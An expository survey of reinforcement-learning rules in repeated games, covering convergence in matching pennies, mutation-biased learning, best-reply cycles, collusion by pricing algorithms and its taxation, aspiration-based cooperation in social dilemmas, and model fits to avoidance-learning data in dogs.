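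### Matching pennies

No such pull exists in matching pennies. Suppose that the winner receives 1 and the loser 0.5. Player A wins if the coins match and shows heads with probability x, while player B wins if they differ and shows heads with probability y. The replicator equations are

- dx/dt = 0.5x(1 − x)(2y − 1),
- dy/dt = 0.5y(1 − y)(1 − 2x).

If A usually shows heads, B becomes more likely to show tails. A then does better with tails and shifts that way, B shifts back to heads, and A follows. The path is a closed loop around the equilibrium, where both show heads half the time. This follows from the equations, because the product

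V = x(1 − x)y(1 − y)

never changes along a path. V is largest at the equilibrium and falls to 0 when either player becomes certain to show one face. A path that starts with A at 0.8 and B at 0.5 therefore keeps returning to that point. It never gets closer to the equilibrium, although each player's average over a whole loop is 0.5.

Two Cross learners do not keep V constant. Adding up the four possible results of a trial, weighted by their probabilities, shows that the average value of V after the trial is exactly

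(1 − θ²)(1 − θ²/4)V.

V therefore shrinks on average, and the learners drift outwards. The drift depends on the square of θ, while the speed around the loop depends on θ itself. The table compares the drift and the speed for pairs that start close to the equilibrium.

| Learning rate | Trials for one loop | Trials for the average V to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 250 | 55 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 5,500 |
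| 0.001 | 25,000 | 550,000 |

Learners with a learning rate of 0.1 leave the loop before completing it once, while those with a rate of 0.001 complete about 22 loops before the average V halves. Slower learners follow the path for longer, but at any fixed rate they eventually leave it, which is consistent with the theorem.

In matching pennies, two players who both use the rule end at one of the four pure outcomes. With a learning rate of 0.5 and both players initially equally likely to show heads or tails, about one pair in ten repeats its first-trial choices on every later trial. If both always show heads, B receives 0.5 each time, although a single switch to tails would bring 1. The game has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, so whichever outcome the players settle on, one of them could do better by switching.

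Randomness is only part of the cause. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) analyzes a continuous form of matching pennies in which both players follow another rule, one with no random choices. The true path is again a circle, but each step is a straight line tangent to the circle, so it ends outside it. With a step size of 0.1, the players' distance from the equilibrium grows by 0.5% per step, and smaller steps slow this growth without stopping it.

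### Adding mutation

Even the exact replicator path can't settle on a mixed equilibrium when each player has its own population. In *Mutation-bias learning*, Bauer, West and colleagues (2026) cite a known result that no such equilibrium attracts all the paths that start near it. They conclude that plain Cross learning cannot learn a mixed equilibrium, and propose a small change to the rule.

After the usual Cross update, their learner adds

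θM(cᵢ − xᵢ)

to the probability of each action, where xᵢ is its probability before the update. The numbers cᵢ describe a fixed mixture, such as equal chances for all actions, and M sets the strength of the pull towards it. In biology, this corresponds to mutation, which keeps producing rare types. No action can now disappear. With a learning rate of 0.01, M at 0.05 and c at 0.5, an action with a probability of 0 rises to 0.00025 on the next trial.

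In the matching pennies game above, the same values turn the loops into inward spirals. Near the equilibrium, the average path's distance from it halves about every 1,400 trials, which is a little more than half a loop. On each trial, the inward pull is proportional to θM and the outward drift is proportional to θ², so the pull is stronger than the drift if θ is small compared with M.

Bauer and colleagues prove that slow learners of this kind follow the replicator equation with the mutation term added. They also prove a long-run result for *stable games*, which include all two-player zero-sum games. For any region around the equilibrium, however small, some values of M and θ make the learners return to that region infinitely often, though they may leave it between visits.

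The mutation term permanently biases the outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it keeps adding some cooperation. With c at 0.5, the average path settles where each player cooperates 9% of the time if M is 0.05, and 2% if M is 0.01. Lowering M brings learners closer to equilibrium, but they take longer to get there.

In simulations, Bauer and colleagues compared the mutation rule with a second variant of theirs and two established, more complicated rules, frequency-adjusted Q-learning and WoLF-PHC. All four converged in matching pennies, though the mutation rule was the slowest, taking about 500,000 steps. They then tested rock-paper-scissors with three, five and nine actions. Frequency-adjusted Q-learning began to fail with five actions, and only the mutation rule still approached the equilibrium reliably with nine. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that the other rules might have worked with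 different settings, but there is no theory for choosing those settings.

Mutation does not guarantee convergence. In a three-player version of matching pennies, the first player wants to match the second, the second wants to match the third, and the third wants to differ from the first. All four rules failed to reach the equilibrium and appeared to circle it. The equation predicts this for the mutation rule, because the equilibrium repels nearby paths when M is small.

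### A population of learners

The replicator dynamics can also describe a large population in which everyone learns, but only if everyone starts with the same mixed strategy. Lahkar and Seymour (2013), in *Reinforcement learning in population games*, derived an equation for how the distribution of mixed strategies changes in such a population of Cross learners, and showed that it reduces to the replicator dynamics under that condition.

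With two actions, the difference is easy to calculate. Suppose that the first action pays more than the second by an amount d. A learner with probability p then moves by θp(1 − p)d on average. If the population's average probability is m, its average moves by

θd[m(1 − m) − variance of p].

As with the groups of rats earlier, a population with more varied habits learns more slowly than a more uniform one with the same average behaviour. In the extreme case, where half the players always take one action and half always take the other, the term in brackets is 0 and nobody changes.

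Lahkar and Seymour examined coordination games, in which people do best by choosing the same action as others. They found that with three actions, the equilibrium the population reaches depends on the variance of the strategies at the start.

In another example, a game with two actions, the average approaches a mixed equilibrium but individuals remain different. Once both actions give the same payoff, d is 0 and no learner's probabilities tend to change on average, whatever they are. If the equilibrium is half and half, some people may take the first action 80% of the time and others 20%. An observer who saw only the totals could wrongly conclude that everyone was choosing between the actions with equal probability.

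### How often does play converge in random games?

In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2018) filled payoff tables with random numbers to investigate whether matching pennies is a rare exception or a typical case. They looked for *best-reply cycles*, in which players who keep choosing their best reply to each other return to where they began. In matching pennies, if A plays heads, B's best reply is tails. A then does best to switch to tails, B to heads, and A back to heads.

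With two actions per player and independent payoffs, one in eight random games consists of such a cycle and has no equilibrium in pure strategies. With 30 actions, 36% of games have no pure equilibrium and 84% contain at least one cycle. Cycles are even more common in competitive games, where a good result for one player tends to be bad for the other. With ten actions and a correlation of −0.7 between the players' payoffs, only 2.7% of games have no cycle.

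Pangallo and colleagues then tested whether the cycles predict how six learning rules behave. One was the Bush-Mosteller rule, with a learning rate of 0.5 and an aspiration level that moved a fifth of the way to the player's average payoff at each step. They generated 1,000 games with 20 actions per player and started each rule from 100 points in every game. Each Bush-Mosteller run lasted 5,000 steps. They counted a run as converged if the probabilities of the players' main actions hardly changed during its last fifth.

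Play converged less often in games where more of the best replies belonged to cycles. For every rule, the share of best replies in cycles accounted for more than three-quarters of the variation in convergence between groups of similar games, although Bush-Mosteller players converged more often than this share predicted. When they failed to converge, they mostly played one action for a while, then switched to another, and each of these periods lasted longer than the one before.

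The reason for the connection is not fully clear. The learners' paths did not closely follow the best-reply cycles, and Pangallo and colleagues suggest that cycles are a sign of more complicated structure in the payoffs. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) has since proved a closer link for the replicator dynamics, under which a cycle is stable exactly when it is stable under best-response dynamics, where players move towards their current best reply.

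The simulations are probably better evidence about the expected motion than about individual learners. To make convergence easier to detect, Pangallo and colleagues replaced the Bush-Mosteller player's single random outcomes with averages, so players could not get locked in by luck. They did not check whether the resting points were Nash equilibria, so the share of runs that reached a Nash equilibrium may be lower than the share that converged.

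The problem gets worse in larger games. In *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics*, Wiese and Heinrich (2021) studied random games in which players take turns choosing their best reply. They proved that the share of games that both converge and have a given number of pure equilibria goes to zero as the number of players or actions grows. A better learning rule can't solve the problem in general, because *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* shows that in some games no dynamics can always lead to a Nash equilibrium. Real games are not random, however, and Pangallo and colleagues leave open whether markets or auctions have features that make cycles rare.

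### Pricing firms that learn to collude

Convergence to equilibrium is not always good for everyone else. The economist Thomas Norman, whose model of two firms with pricing software appeared earlier as an example of the Cross rule, used it to study collusion. In each round of competition, a firm charges a high price (cooperates) or a low one (defects), with these profits:

| | Other firm charges high | Other firm charges low |
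|---|---|---|
| **Charge high** | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.5 |
| **Charge low** | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.2 |

In Norman's model, the software chooses a pricing rule rather than a price. If it chose a price, slow Cross learners would approach mutual defection, as in the example above. A pricing rule specifies whether to charge the high or low price after each of the four possible results of the previous round, so there are 16 rules. The two firms apply their chosen rules over an endless series of rounds. Each firm then receives its average profit and updates its probabilities for the 16 rules before the next series.

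Norman ran 100 simulations of 50,000 updates for each of three learning rates. With a rate of 1, the firms often ended with rules that were not in equilibrium. With a rate of 0.01, almost all of them ended with the same rule, "grim trigger", under which a firm charges the high price only as long as both firms have always done so. A firm that undercuts a rival using this rule gains once and then earns at most 0.2 per round, so two firms using it have no reason to change. If they start with high prices, they keep them for ever. If they start at random, both charge the high price in the first round only a quarter of the time, and the average profit is about 0.25.

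Part of this result follows from the replicator theorem. Norman proves that if slow learners start with some chance of using every rule and their behavior settles, it settles at an equilibrium. But the pricing game has many equilibria, including one where both firms always charge the low price. The proof doesn't explain why the simulated firms reached a collusive one, and Norman leaves that question open.

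Norman then designed a tax to remove the collusion. It charges each firm for the harm its pricing rule currently does to others. He assumes that any profit above 0.2 comes directly from consumers, and that high prices cause a further loss to society equal to half of the firms' combined excess profit. Under these assumptions, each firm pays its own expected profit plus the whole of the expected loss. If both charge the high price, the combined excess is 0.4 and the loss is 0.2, so each firm earns 0.4 and pays 0.6. If both charge the low price, each earns 0.2 and pays 0.2. Because the tax cancels out a firm's profit, the firm can improve its result only by reducing the loss.

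With this tax and a learning rate of 0.01, most simulated firms learned to always charge the low price. The chance that both ended with grim trigger fell to 1.2%. Norman also proves that, under certain conditions, slow learners will at some point come close to the best outcome for firms and consumers together. One condition is that society benefits when firms use a mixture of pricing rules rather than all using the same one. Otherwise, the taxed game could have several stable equilibria.

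The regulator does not need to know the best outcome in advance, because the tax depends only on the current harm. But it does need to know how the firms' rules affect each other and consumers, and to see the probabilities inside each firm's software as well as the prices it charges. Norman therefore suggests requiring firms to submit their strategies to a shared platform that sets prices for them.

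## Can players with aspiration levels learn to cooperate?

Slow Cross learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma drift towards mutual defection, because even its low payoff reinforces defecting. If the players instead have aspiration levels above that payoff, mutual defection makes both of them more likely to cooperate.

In *Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (2002), the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache simulated pairs of players who used the aspiration version of the rule in three games. In each game, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each has some reason to defect. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the games look like this.

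| Game | T (defect alone) | R (both cooperate) | P (both defect) | S (cooperate alone) | Reason to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Greed and fear |
| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Greed |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Fear |

Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A player gets the highest payoff by defecting (driving straight) when the other cooperates (swerves), but if both defect, they crash. In Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Mutual cooperation gives the highest payoff, but a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing.

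If the aspiration level A is 2, all three games work like the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma example. Both players become more likely to cooperate after choosing the same action, and more likely to defect after choosing different ones.

### How a lucky run becomes permanent

Macy and Flache attributed cooperation to chance. Two players who each cooperate half the time will both cooperate in a quarter of rounds. If they happen to do so several times in a row, each success makes the next more likely, and the run can sustain itself. In a companion paper, Flache and Macy (2002) called this *stochastic collusion*, a random walk into cooperation by players who look only at past payoffs and need not expect anything in return.

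In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a learning rate of 0.5, each round of mutual cooperation multiplies both players' probability of defecting by 0.75. If both start by cooperating with probability p, the chance that they cooperate in every round for ever is

∏ [1 − (1 − p) × 0.75ⁿ]², for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

This is about 44% if p is 0.9, but less than 1% if p is 0.5. A pair whose run breaks can start another, because each mutual defection makes both players more likely to cooperate.

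### Two kinds of equilibrium

Macy and Flache described two kinds of state that attract the players, and Izquierdo and colleagues later defined them exactly. A *self-reinforcing equilibrium* is an absorbing state in which both players receive a positive stimulus. Each outcome that gives both players a payoff above their aspiration level has one. When A is 2, the only self-reinforcing equilibrium in each of the three games is for both players to cooperate with certainty. A self-reinforcing equilibrium doesn't have to be a Nash equilibrium, and mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma isn't one.

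A *self-correcting equilibrium* is a point where reward and punishment balance. Flache and Macy required only that the expected motion be zero there and that both reward and punishment be possible. Izquierdo and colleagues found that this definition admits points that do not correct anything. In the Stag Hunt with A at 0.5, for example, if both players cooperate with the same probability p and have a learning rate l, the expected change in p is

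(l/7) × p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The expected motion is zero when p is 0.5. But if p rises slightly above 0.5, it tends to keep rising, and if it falls slightly below, it tends to keep falling. Izquierdo and colleagues therefore also require stability, meaning that paths of the expected motion that start close enough to the point stay close and approach it.

Under their definitions, a state can be of both kinds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the aspiration level A at 0.5, mutual defection is self-reinforcing because it satisfies both players, and the expected motion from nearby states also leads back to it.

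### The Prisoner's Dilemma with an aspiration level of 2

Here the two kinds of equilibrium are far apart. Suppose both players cooperate with the same probability p. The table gives the effect of each outcome on one player.

| Outcome | Probability | Change in p |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | p² | +l(1 − p)/2 |
| Only this player cooperates | p(1 − p) | −lp |
| Only the other player cooperates | p(1 − p) | −lp |
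| Both defect | (1 − p)² | +l(1 − p)/2 |

Weighting each change by its probability gives an expected change of

(l/2)(1 − p)[(1 − p)² − 3p²].

This is zero when p is 1 and when (1 − p)² = 3p², which gives p = 1/(1 + √3), or about 0.37. On average, p rises when it is below 0.37 and falls when it is above, so 0.37 is the self-correcting equilibrium. Players who stay near it both cooperate in only 13% of rounds and both defect in 40%. In Chicken and the Stag Hunt, the same calculation gives 0.5.

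Lasting cooperation is possible even though p falls on average when it is very close to 1. At p = 0.9 with a learning rate of 0.5, the players choose the same action 82% of the time, and p then rises slightly. The other 18% of the time, p halves, which makes the average change −0.06. The longer a pair avoids one of these large falls, the less likely one becomes, because p keeps rising towards 1.

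In some of Macy and Flache's experiments, every simulated pair locked into mutual cooperation. This puzzled Izquierdo and colleagues because, under the rule, a player's probability of cooperating, p, can approach 1 but never reach it in a finite number of rounds, so another defection is always possible. They suggest that a program that shows a probability of exactly 1 may have rounded it. The players can still cooperate forever without p reaching 1, since an endless run of cooperation has a positive probability.

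### Why slow learners can take so long

With a low learning rate, play goes through three phases, which Izquierdo and colleagues name using terms from the economists Ken Binmore, Larry Samuelson and Richard Vaughan.

- In the *medium run*, the players follow the expected motion towards the self-correcting equilibrium.
- In the *long run*, they linger near it.
- In the *ultralong run*, a chance series of successes takes them to mutual cooperation.

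Izquierdo (2008) proves in *Advancing Learning and Evolutionary Game Theory with an Application to Social Dilemmas* that slow learners behave this way in the first two phases. The proof extends Börgers and Sarin's theorem to players whose aspiration levels exceed some of the payoffs, and the same limit on the number of rounds applies.

The phases can differ greatly in length. With a learning rate of 1/16, when players are near 0.37, the expected motion halves their distance from it about every ten rounds, so players who start at 0.5 get close within a few dozen rounds. In 1,000 simulated runs by Izquierdo and colleagues, players with this learning rate were still clustered around 0.37 after 2,097,152 rounds. With a learning rate of 0.5, nearly all were almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds.

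A pair needs seven rounds of mutual cooperation in a row to raise each player's probability of cooperating from 0.37 to 0.9 with a learning rate of 0.5, and 59 with a learning rate of 1/16. The table gives the chance that a pair will cooperate in every future round.

| Learning rate | Starting from 0.37 | Starting from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15% | 44% |
| 0.25 | 0.0003% | 19% |
| 0.0625 | About 2 in 10²² | 0.14% |

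Pairs can also escape in less direct ways, so these figures understate their overall chances, but they show how quickly the chances shrink as learning slows. From 0.37, halving the learning rate roughly squares the probability of an unbroken run. Slow learning helped a single reward-inaction learner by making lock-in on the worse action unlikely, but in this game it also keeps the players from reaching the outcome that would benefit them both.

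Izquierdo thinks that real social systems are probably not in their final phase when researchers observe them, because they keep adapting and reorganising. If so, researchers studying slow learners would test the prediction of 37% cooperation, not 100%.

### Which aspiration levels lead to cooperation?

The eventual outcome depends on how A compares with the *maximin*, the highest payoff a player can guarantee with a single action, whatever the other player does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the maximin is 1, which a player guarantees by defecting.

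Izquierdo proves that if both players' aspiration levels exceed their maximin payoffs and a self-reinforcing equilibrium exists, play converges to such an equilibrium with probability 1. In the three games, mutual cooperation is the only such equilibrium when the aspiration level A lies between the maximin and R, the payoff for mutual cooperation. Players with aspirations in that range therefore eventually learn to cooperate, whatever their starting probabilities and learning rates. The theorem assumes that A does not equal any payoff.

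| Aspiration level | Outcomes that satisfy both players | Eventual behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | All four | Lock-in on any of the four |
| Between 0 and 1 | Mutual cooperation, mutual defection | Lock-in on either |
| Between 1 and 3 | Mutual cooperation | Mutual cooperation |
| Above 3 | None | Both players keep changing their behaviour |

Players with low aspirations can settle for mutual defection. When Izquierdo and colleagues set A and the learning rate to 0.5, and started both players with a 0.9 probability of cooperating, about 70% of pairs ended in mutual cooperation and 30% in mutual defection. With A at 0.5, the expected change in p is −(l/7)p(1 − p)(1 + 2p), which is negative for every p between 0 and 1, so slow learners tend to end up in mutual defection even if they start by cooperating 90% of the time.

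Players with high aspirations cannot settle on cooperation, because it disappoints them. If A is 3.5, the payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation makes both players less likely to cooperate again. The expected change in their behavior is zero when each cooperates about 43% of the time, which is slightly more than when A is 2. But these players have no absorbing state, so they can never permanently improve on this rate.

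Izquierdo also shows that a self-reinforcing equilibrium is always unstable under the expected motion if it is not a Nash equilibrium, as with mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But some Nash equilibria are unstable too. In the Stag Hunt with an aspiration level of 2, a player who abandons mutual cooperation gets 3 instead of 4, yet the expected motion still leads away from mutual cooperation. This happens because the defector is satisfied with 3, while the other player gets 0 and becomes much less likely to cooperate. Stability therefore depends on how a deviation affects both players, not only on whether it benefits the one who deviates.

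### What occasional mistakes do

Izquierdo and colleagues also gave players a small probability, in every round, of taking an action other than the one they chose. This removes every absorbing state in the three games, because someone will eventually defect by mistake, however long the players have cooperated.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with A at 2 and a learning rate of 0.5, one mistaken defection cuts both players' probability of cooperating from almost 1 to about 0.5. If each player makes a mistake once in 1,000 rounds, this happens about every 500 rounds. In the simulations, such pairs soon returned to cooperation and stayed there until the next mistake. With a learning rate of 0.25, they usually took much longer to return, so they spent more time with a probability of cooperating near 0.37. More frequent mistakes reduced cooperation further.

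When A is 0.5, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both self-reinforcing, and mistakes also change which one lasts. One mistaken defection is enough to lead a pair away from mutual cooperation. If the pair is near mutual defection, however, one mistaken act of cooperation makes both players even more likely to defect, because the cooperator gets a disappointing 0 and the defector gets 4. Their tendency to defect would weaken only if both cooperated at the same time. The simulations suggest that, as mistakes become very rare, play concentrates on mutual defection, even for pairs that would usually have settled on cooperation without mistakes.

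### When aspirations adapt

The players cannot know that 2 is a suitable aspiration level in this game. As with a single learner, one remedy is to tie aspirations to the payoffs the players receive.

Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1994), in *Aspirations, adaptive learning and cooperation in repeated games*, require each player's aspiration level to equal the long-run average payoff that learning with that aspiration produces. The outcome must also survive rare occasions when a player starts again with a random strategy. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma always meets both requirements.

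They explain this by considering what happens when one of two cooperating players tries defecting. Both aspire to about 3. The defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0, so both become more inclined to defect. Soon both defect and get 1, which disappoints them, and they begin to return to cooperation together. This pattern resembles deliberate punishment, though neither player intends it, and it relies on the same two players meeting repeatedly. In a large population where players keep changing partners, a defector could keep the gain.

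Bendor and his co-authors also find that players generally can't remain for ever at a mixture of actions that pays both less than some pure outcome would. Slow learners can stay near one for a long time, however. Suppose that aspirations change much more slowly than choice probabilities, and that both players currently aspire to 5/3. The expected motion then balances where each cooperates a third of the time, and the average payoff there is

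(1/9) × 3 + (2/9) × 4 + (2/9) × 0 + (4/9) × 1 = 5/3.

On average, the players get exactly what they aspire to, so their aspirations have no tendency to change either. As at 0.37, only an unlikely series of successes would take them to full cooperation. Letting aspirations follow experience therefore does not by itself solve the problem of slow escape.

Later theorists let aspirations change during the game. Karandikar, Mookherjee, Ray and Vega-Redondo showed in 1998 that mutual cooperation results if aspirations adapt slowly enough and occasionally receive small random shocks. In 2001, Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray derived long-run predictions for a wide range of reinforcement rules. As Izquierdo and colleagues point out, this work assumes *inertia*, a bias towards repeating the last action. Macy and Flache's rule has no such bias, so the results do not apply to it.

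Masuda and Nakamura (2018), in *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level*, tested the two approaches by simulation, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each round, a player's aspiration level moves a fraction h of the way to the payoff just received. With Macy and Flache's formula for the stimulus, pairs cooperated much less than with a new formula,

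s = tanh[β(payoff − A)].

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 along an S-shaped curve, and a higher β makes it steeper. There is no longer a separate learning rate, so the stimulus alone sets the size of the step. If a player with an aspiration level of 2.25 receives 3 for mutual cooperation, Macy and Flache's formula gives a stimulus of 0.27, while the new one gives 0.98 when β is 3. A single success under the new formula therefore moves the player almost all the way to certain cooperation.

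Pairs mostly cooperated when β was above about 2.7 and aspirations did not adapt too fast. They usually reached cooperation within 100 rounds, and mistakes in 10% of actions reduced cooperation only somewhat.

With such a steep response, players follow *win-stay, lose-shift*, repeating an action if it satisfied them and switching if it didn't. Köke, Lange and Nicklisch (2026), in *Cooperative protection against stochastic losses*, observed a similar tendency in people playing a four-person Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players who respond this way recover quickly from a mistake. If one defects by accident, the other switches to defection in the next round, and then both switch back to cooperation.

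This recovery fails if aspirations change too fast. Suppose h is 1, so that each player aspires to the previous round's payoff, and one of two cooperating players defects by mistake.

| Round | Actions of players 1 and 2 | Payoffs | Aspiration levels during the round | Who switches next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defect (mistake), cooperate | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | Player 2 |
| 2 | Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | Player 1 |
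| 3 | Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | 1, 1 | Player 1 |
| 4 | Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 0, 5 | Player 2 |
| 5 | Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | Player 2 |

From here the players repeat rounds 2 to 5 until another mistake occurs. Mutual defection disappoints only the player who has just received a payoff of 5, so the two players never return to cooperating at the same time.

If h is very small, both players still aspire to about 3 after the mistake, so both switch back to cooperation together. Receiving the temptation payoff of 5 raises the defector's aspiration level by 2h, and receiving 1 in the next round lowers it by slightly more, so a payoff of 3 is enough again. If the temptation were 6, the defector would end up aspiring to slightly more than 3, find mutual cooperation disappointing, and defect again. This fits a result that Masuda and Nakamura cite from Posch, Pichler and Sigmund (1999),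 who found that slowly adapting players cooperate only if the temptation is not too large.

Adaptive aspirations also protect a player from exploitation. Against an opponent who always defects, a win-stay, lose-shift player who always aspires to 2 is never satisfied, so it alternates between cooperating and defecting and averages 0.5 per round. In Masuda and Nakamura's simulations with β at 3 and h at 0.3, a player with an adaptive aspiration level learned to defect against this opponent and averaged about 1. It earned over 4.5 per round by exploiting an opponent who always cooperated. Against tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's previous action, it earned about 2.5, although constant cooperation would have earned about 3. These players have therefore learned to cooperate only with partners who respond to them in the right way.

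### Could such learners evolve?

If aspiration learners do well against many opponents, natural selection might favour them. Masuda and Nakamura began one simulation with 25 learners among 2,560 non-learning players whose next action depended only on the previous round. Players tended to copy others with higher payoffs, and the learners eventually took over the population.

Tanabe and Masuda (2018), in *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels*, asked whether learning could evolve in a population that had none. They simulated 500 players, each playing 200 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma against every other player, with payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0. Each player inherited an initial aspiration level and a value of h, both subject to small mutations. At the start, h was 0 for everyone and aspirations were so low that every payoff was satisfactory.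 Everyone began each game by defecting, so defection was the norm.

Evolution to cooperation went through three stages.

- The average h rose, because learners could raise their aspirations during a game until mutual defection no longer satisfied them.
- The initial aspiration level slowly rose above 2, the payoff for mutual defection. Players then no longer had to spend many rounds raising it.
- The average h fell again around the time when players with high initial aspirations took over.

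In five runs, the first stage took about 26,000 generations on average, and the second ended after about 376,000. Without learning, the population is likely to get stuck with aspirations just below 2, because a lone player who aspires to more does worse than the others.

Mistakes, which damaged cooperation between players with fixed aspirations, are necessary here. Two learners who defect against each other gradually come to aspire to a payoff of 2 and are content with it. The table shows how one accidental act of cooperation can lead them out of mutual defection when h is 0.1 and players always switch after a disappointment.

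| Round | Actions of players 1 and 2 | Payoffs | Aspiration levels after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate (mistake), defect | 0, 5 | 1.80, 2.30 |
| 2 | Defect, defect | 2, 2 | 1.82, 2.27 |
| 3 | Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 2.14, 2.04 |
| 4 | Defect, defect | 2, 2 | 2.12, 2.04 |
| 5 | Cooperate, cooperate | 4, 4 | 2.31, 2.23 |

After round 3, both players aspire to more than 2, so mutual defection in round 4 disappoints them both and they switch to cooperation together. Tanabe and Masuda show that this works only if h is below about 0.18. With a higher h, player 2's aspiration level would fall below 2 after the payoff of 0 in round 3. Some mistakes are also necessary, but if players make them in 10% of their actions, cooperators no longer resist invasion by players with lower aspirations.

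Tanabe and Masuda interpret their result as an example of the *Baldwin effect*, in which the ability to learn a behaviour helps a population to evolve it as an inborn trait. In the basic model, h drifts at random after the third stage because learning carries no penalty. When they added a moderate penalty for learning, h first rose, then fell and stayed low once the players' initial aspirations were high enough.

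### Larger groups

The theorem about eventual cooperation extends to a population in which two randomly chosen players meet in each round. Izquierdo shows that if all players have a fixed aspiration level between the maximin payoff and the payoff for mutual cooperation, they all eventually cooperate. The more players there are, the longer this takes. Since a single pair of slow learners can take more than two million rounds, the result is unlikely to describe a large population that learns slowly.

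Aspirations can also depend on how others are doing. Dixon (2000) modelled an economy of many markets, each with a few competing firms, where every firm aspires to the economy-wide average profit. He found strong long-run pressure towards collusion. The reason is easiest to see if the markets are identical and have two firms each. Firms that share the highest possible joint profit can never fall below the average, so they have no reason to change. Firms in a price war fall below it as soon as other markets do better, and then try something else.

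*Strategies for updating rules driven by reinforcement learning to solve social dilemmas* (Wang, Yu and Lu, 2026) uses the Bush-Mosteller formula only to score players' past performance. In its simulations, 40,000 players on a square grid play a simplified Prisoner's Dilemma with their four nearest neighbours. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1, defecting against a cooperator gives slightly more, and a player whose neighbour defects gets 0. Each player keeps the same action until it copies a neighbour's, rather than choosing actions from learned probabilities. It is more likely to copy a neighbour with a higher payoff and a higher score.

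Cooperators quickly died out when players ignored the scores, but survived when players took them into account. Giving the scores more weight increased cooperation, and a higher aspiration level reduced it.

These results depend on the score, which uses the formula for the probability of cooperating and so rises when a cooperator does well and falls when a defector does well. In the main simulations, the aspiration level is 2 and β is 2. If a player with a score of 0.5 cooperates and has three cooperating neighbours, they earn 3 and the score rises to 0.98. If the same player defects and earns 2.2, that also exceeds the aspiration level, but the score falls to 0.31. If they defect and earn nothing, the score rises to almost 1. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their rule amplifies the value of cooperation and reduces that of defection. Because the rule already favours cooperation, the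 simulation does not test whether players with aspiration levels would come to prefer it.

### Does cooperation depend on tuned parameters?

A critic could argue that players in these models cooperate because the modellers chose parameter values that favour cooperation. Masuda and Nakamura themselves list several earlier studies in which reinforcement learners did badly in social dilemmas. When Flache and Macy combined the Bush-Mosteller model with a related one, they also found hidden assumptions that limited the generality of earlier results.

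Players can learn to cooperate with a wide range of aspiration levels. The level must be above the maximin, which is the payoff that defection guarantees, and no higher than the payoff for mutual cooperation. In the standard example, this range covers half of the distance between the lowest and highest payoffs. Players whose aspirations adapt at a moderate speed can also reach this range from many starting levels. In Masuda and Nakamura's simulations, the initial aspiration level affected cooperation over 1,000 rounds only if h, the speed of adaptation, was below about 0.03.

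The reply is less convincing for the size of the learning step. With fixed aspirations, the theorem guarantees eventual cooperation at any learning rate, but slow learners may not reach it in a realistic time. With adaptive aspirations, the simulated players need a steep response to each payoff to cooperate. Such a response might evolve, but Tanabe and Masuda did not test this. They let the initial aspiration level and h evolve but fixed β at 3, which they chose because it was high enough to support cooperation.

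Other learning methods also need suitable parameters to produce cooperation. *Temporal-difference learning*, a standard method in computer science, updates estimates of future reward. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* examines two such learners and finds that their most robust form of cooperation is again win-stay, lose-shift. It is stable only if the players rarely explore other actions and care a great deal about future rewards. Noise in the learning process also affects whether they cooperate, as it does for Macy and Flache's players. Although the Bush-Mosteller rule shares this need with other methods, anyone who uses it to model real players still has to show that they have the learning rates and aspirations it assumes.

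## How well does the model fit the behaviour of animals and people?

The model often fits the average choices of a group well. Matching the order of successes and failures in each individual's record is a harder test, because very different kinds of learner can produce the same average.

### Dogs that learned to avoid a shock

The best-known data come from the psychologists Richard Solomon and Lyman Wynne, who trained 30 dogs for 25 trials each. Each dog stood in one half of a box divided by a barrier. The light above it went out, and if the dog did not jump the barrier within ten seconds, it got a shock from the floor that lasted until it jumped. No dog avoided the shock on the first trial, but by the twentieth nearly all did.

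Bush and Mosteller gave avoidance and shock an operator each. Both operators make a quick jump more likely, since even a shocked dog finds that jumping ends the pain. Let q be the probability that the dog fails to jump in time, which starts at 1. By their estimates,

- each avoidance multiplies q by 0.80;
- each shock multiplies q by 0.92.

The two operators have the same limit point, so their order makes no difference. After a avoidances and b shocks,

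q = 0.80ᵃ × 0.92ᵇ.

In the model, the learning rates are 0.2 for an avoidance and 0.08 for a shock, so one avoidance teaches a dog about as much as 2.7 shocks do. A dog that has had five shocks and two avoidances, in any order, has a 42% chance of a shock on the next trial.

Bush and Mosteller then simulated 30 "stat-dogs" with these two numbers and compared them with the real dogs.

| Average per dog | Real dogs | Simulated dogs |
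|---|---|---|
| Trials before the first avoidance | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Total shocks | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| Trial of the last shock | 11.3 | 12.5 |
| Switches between shock and avoidance | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| Longest run of shocks | 4.7 | 4.3 |

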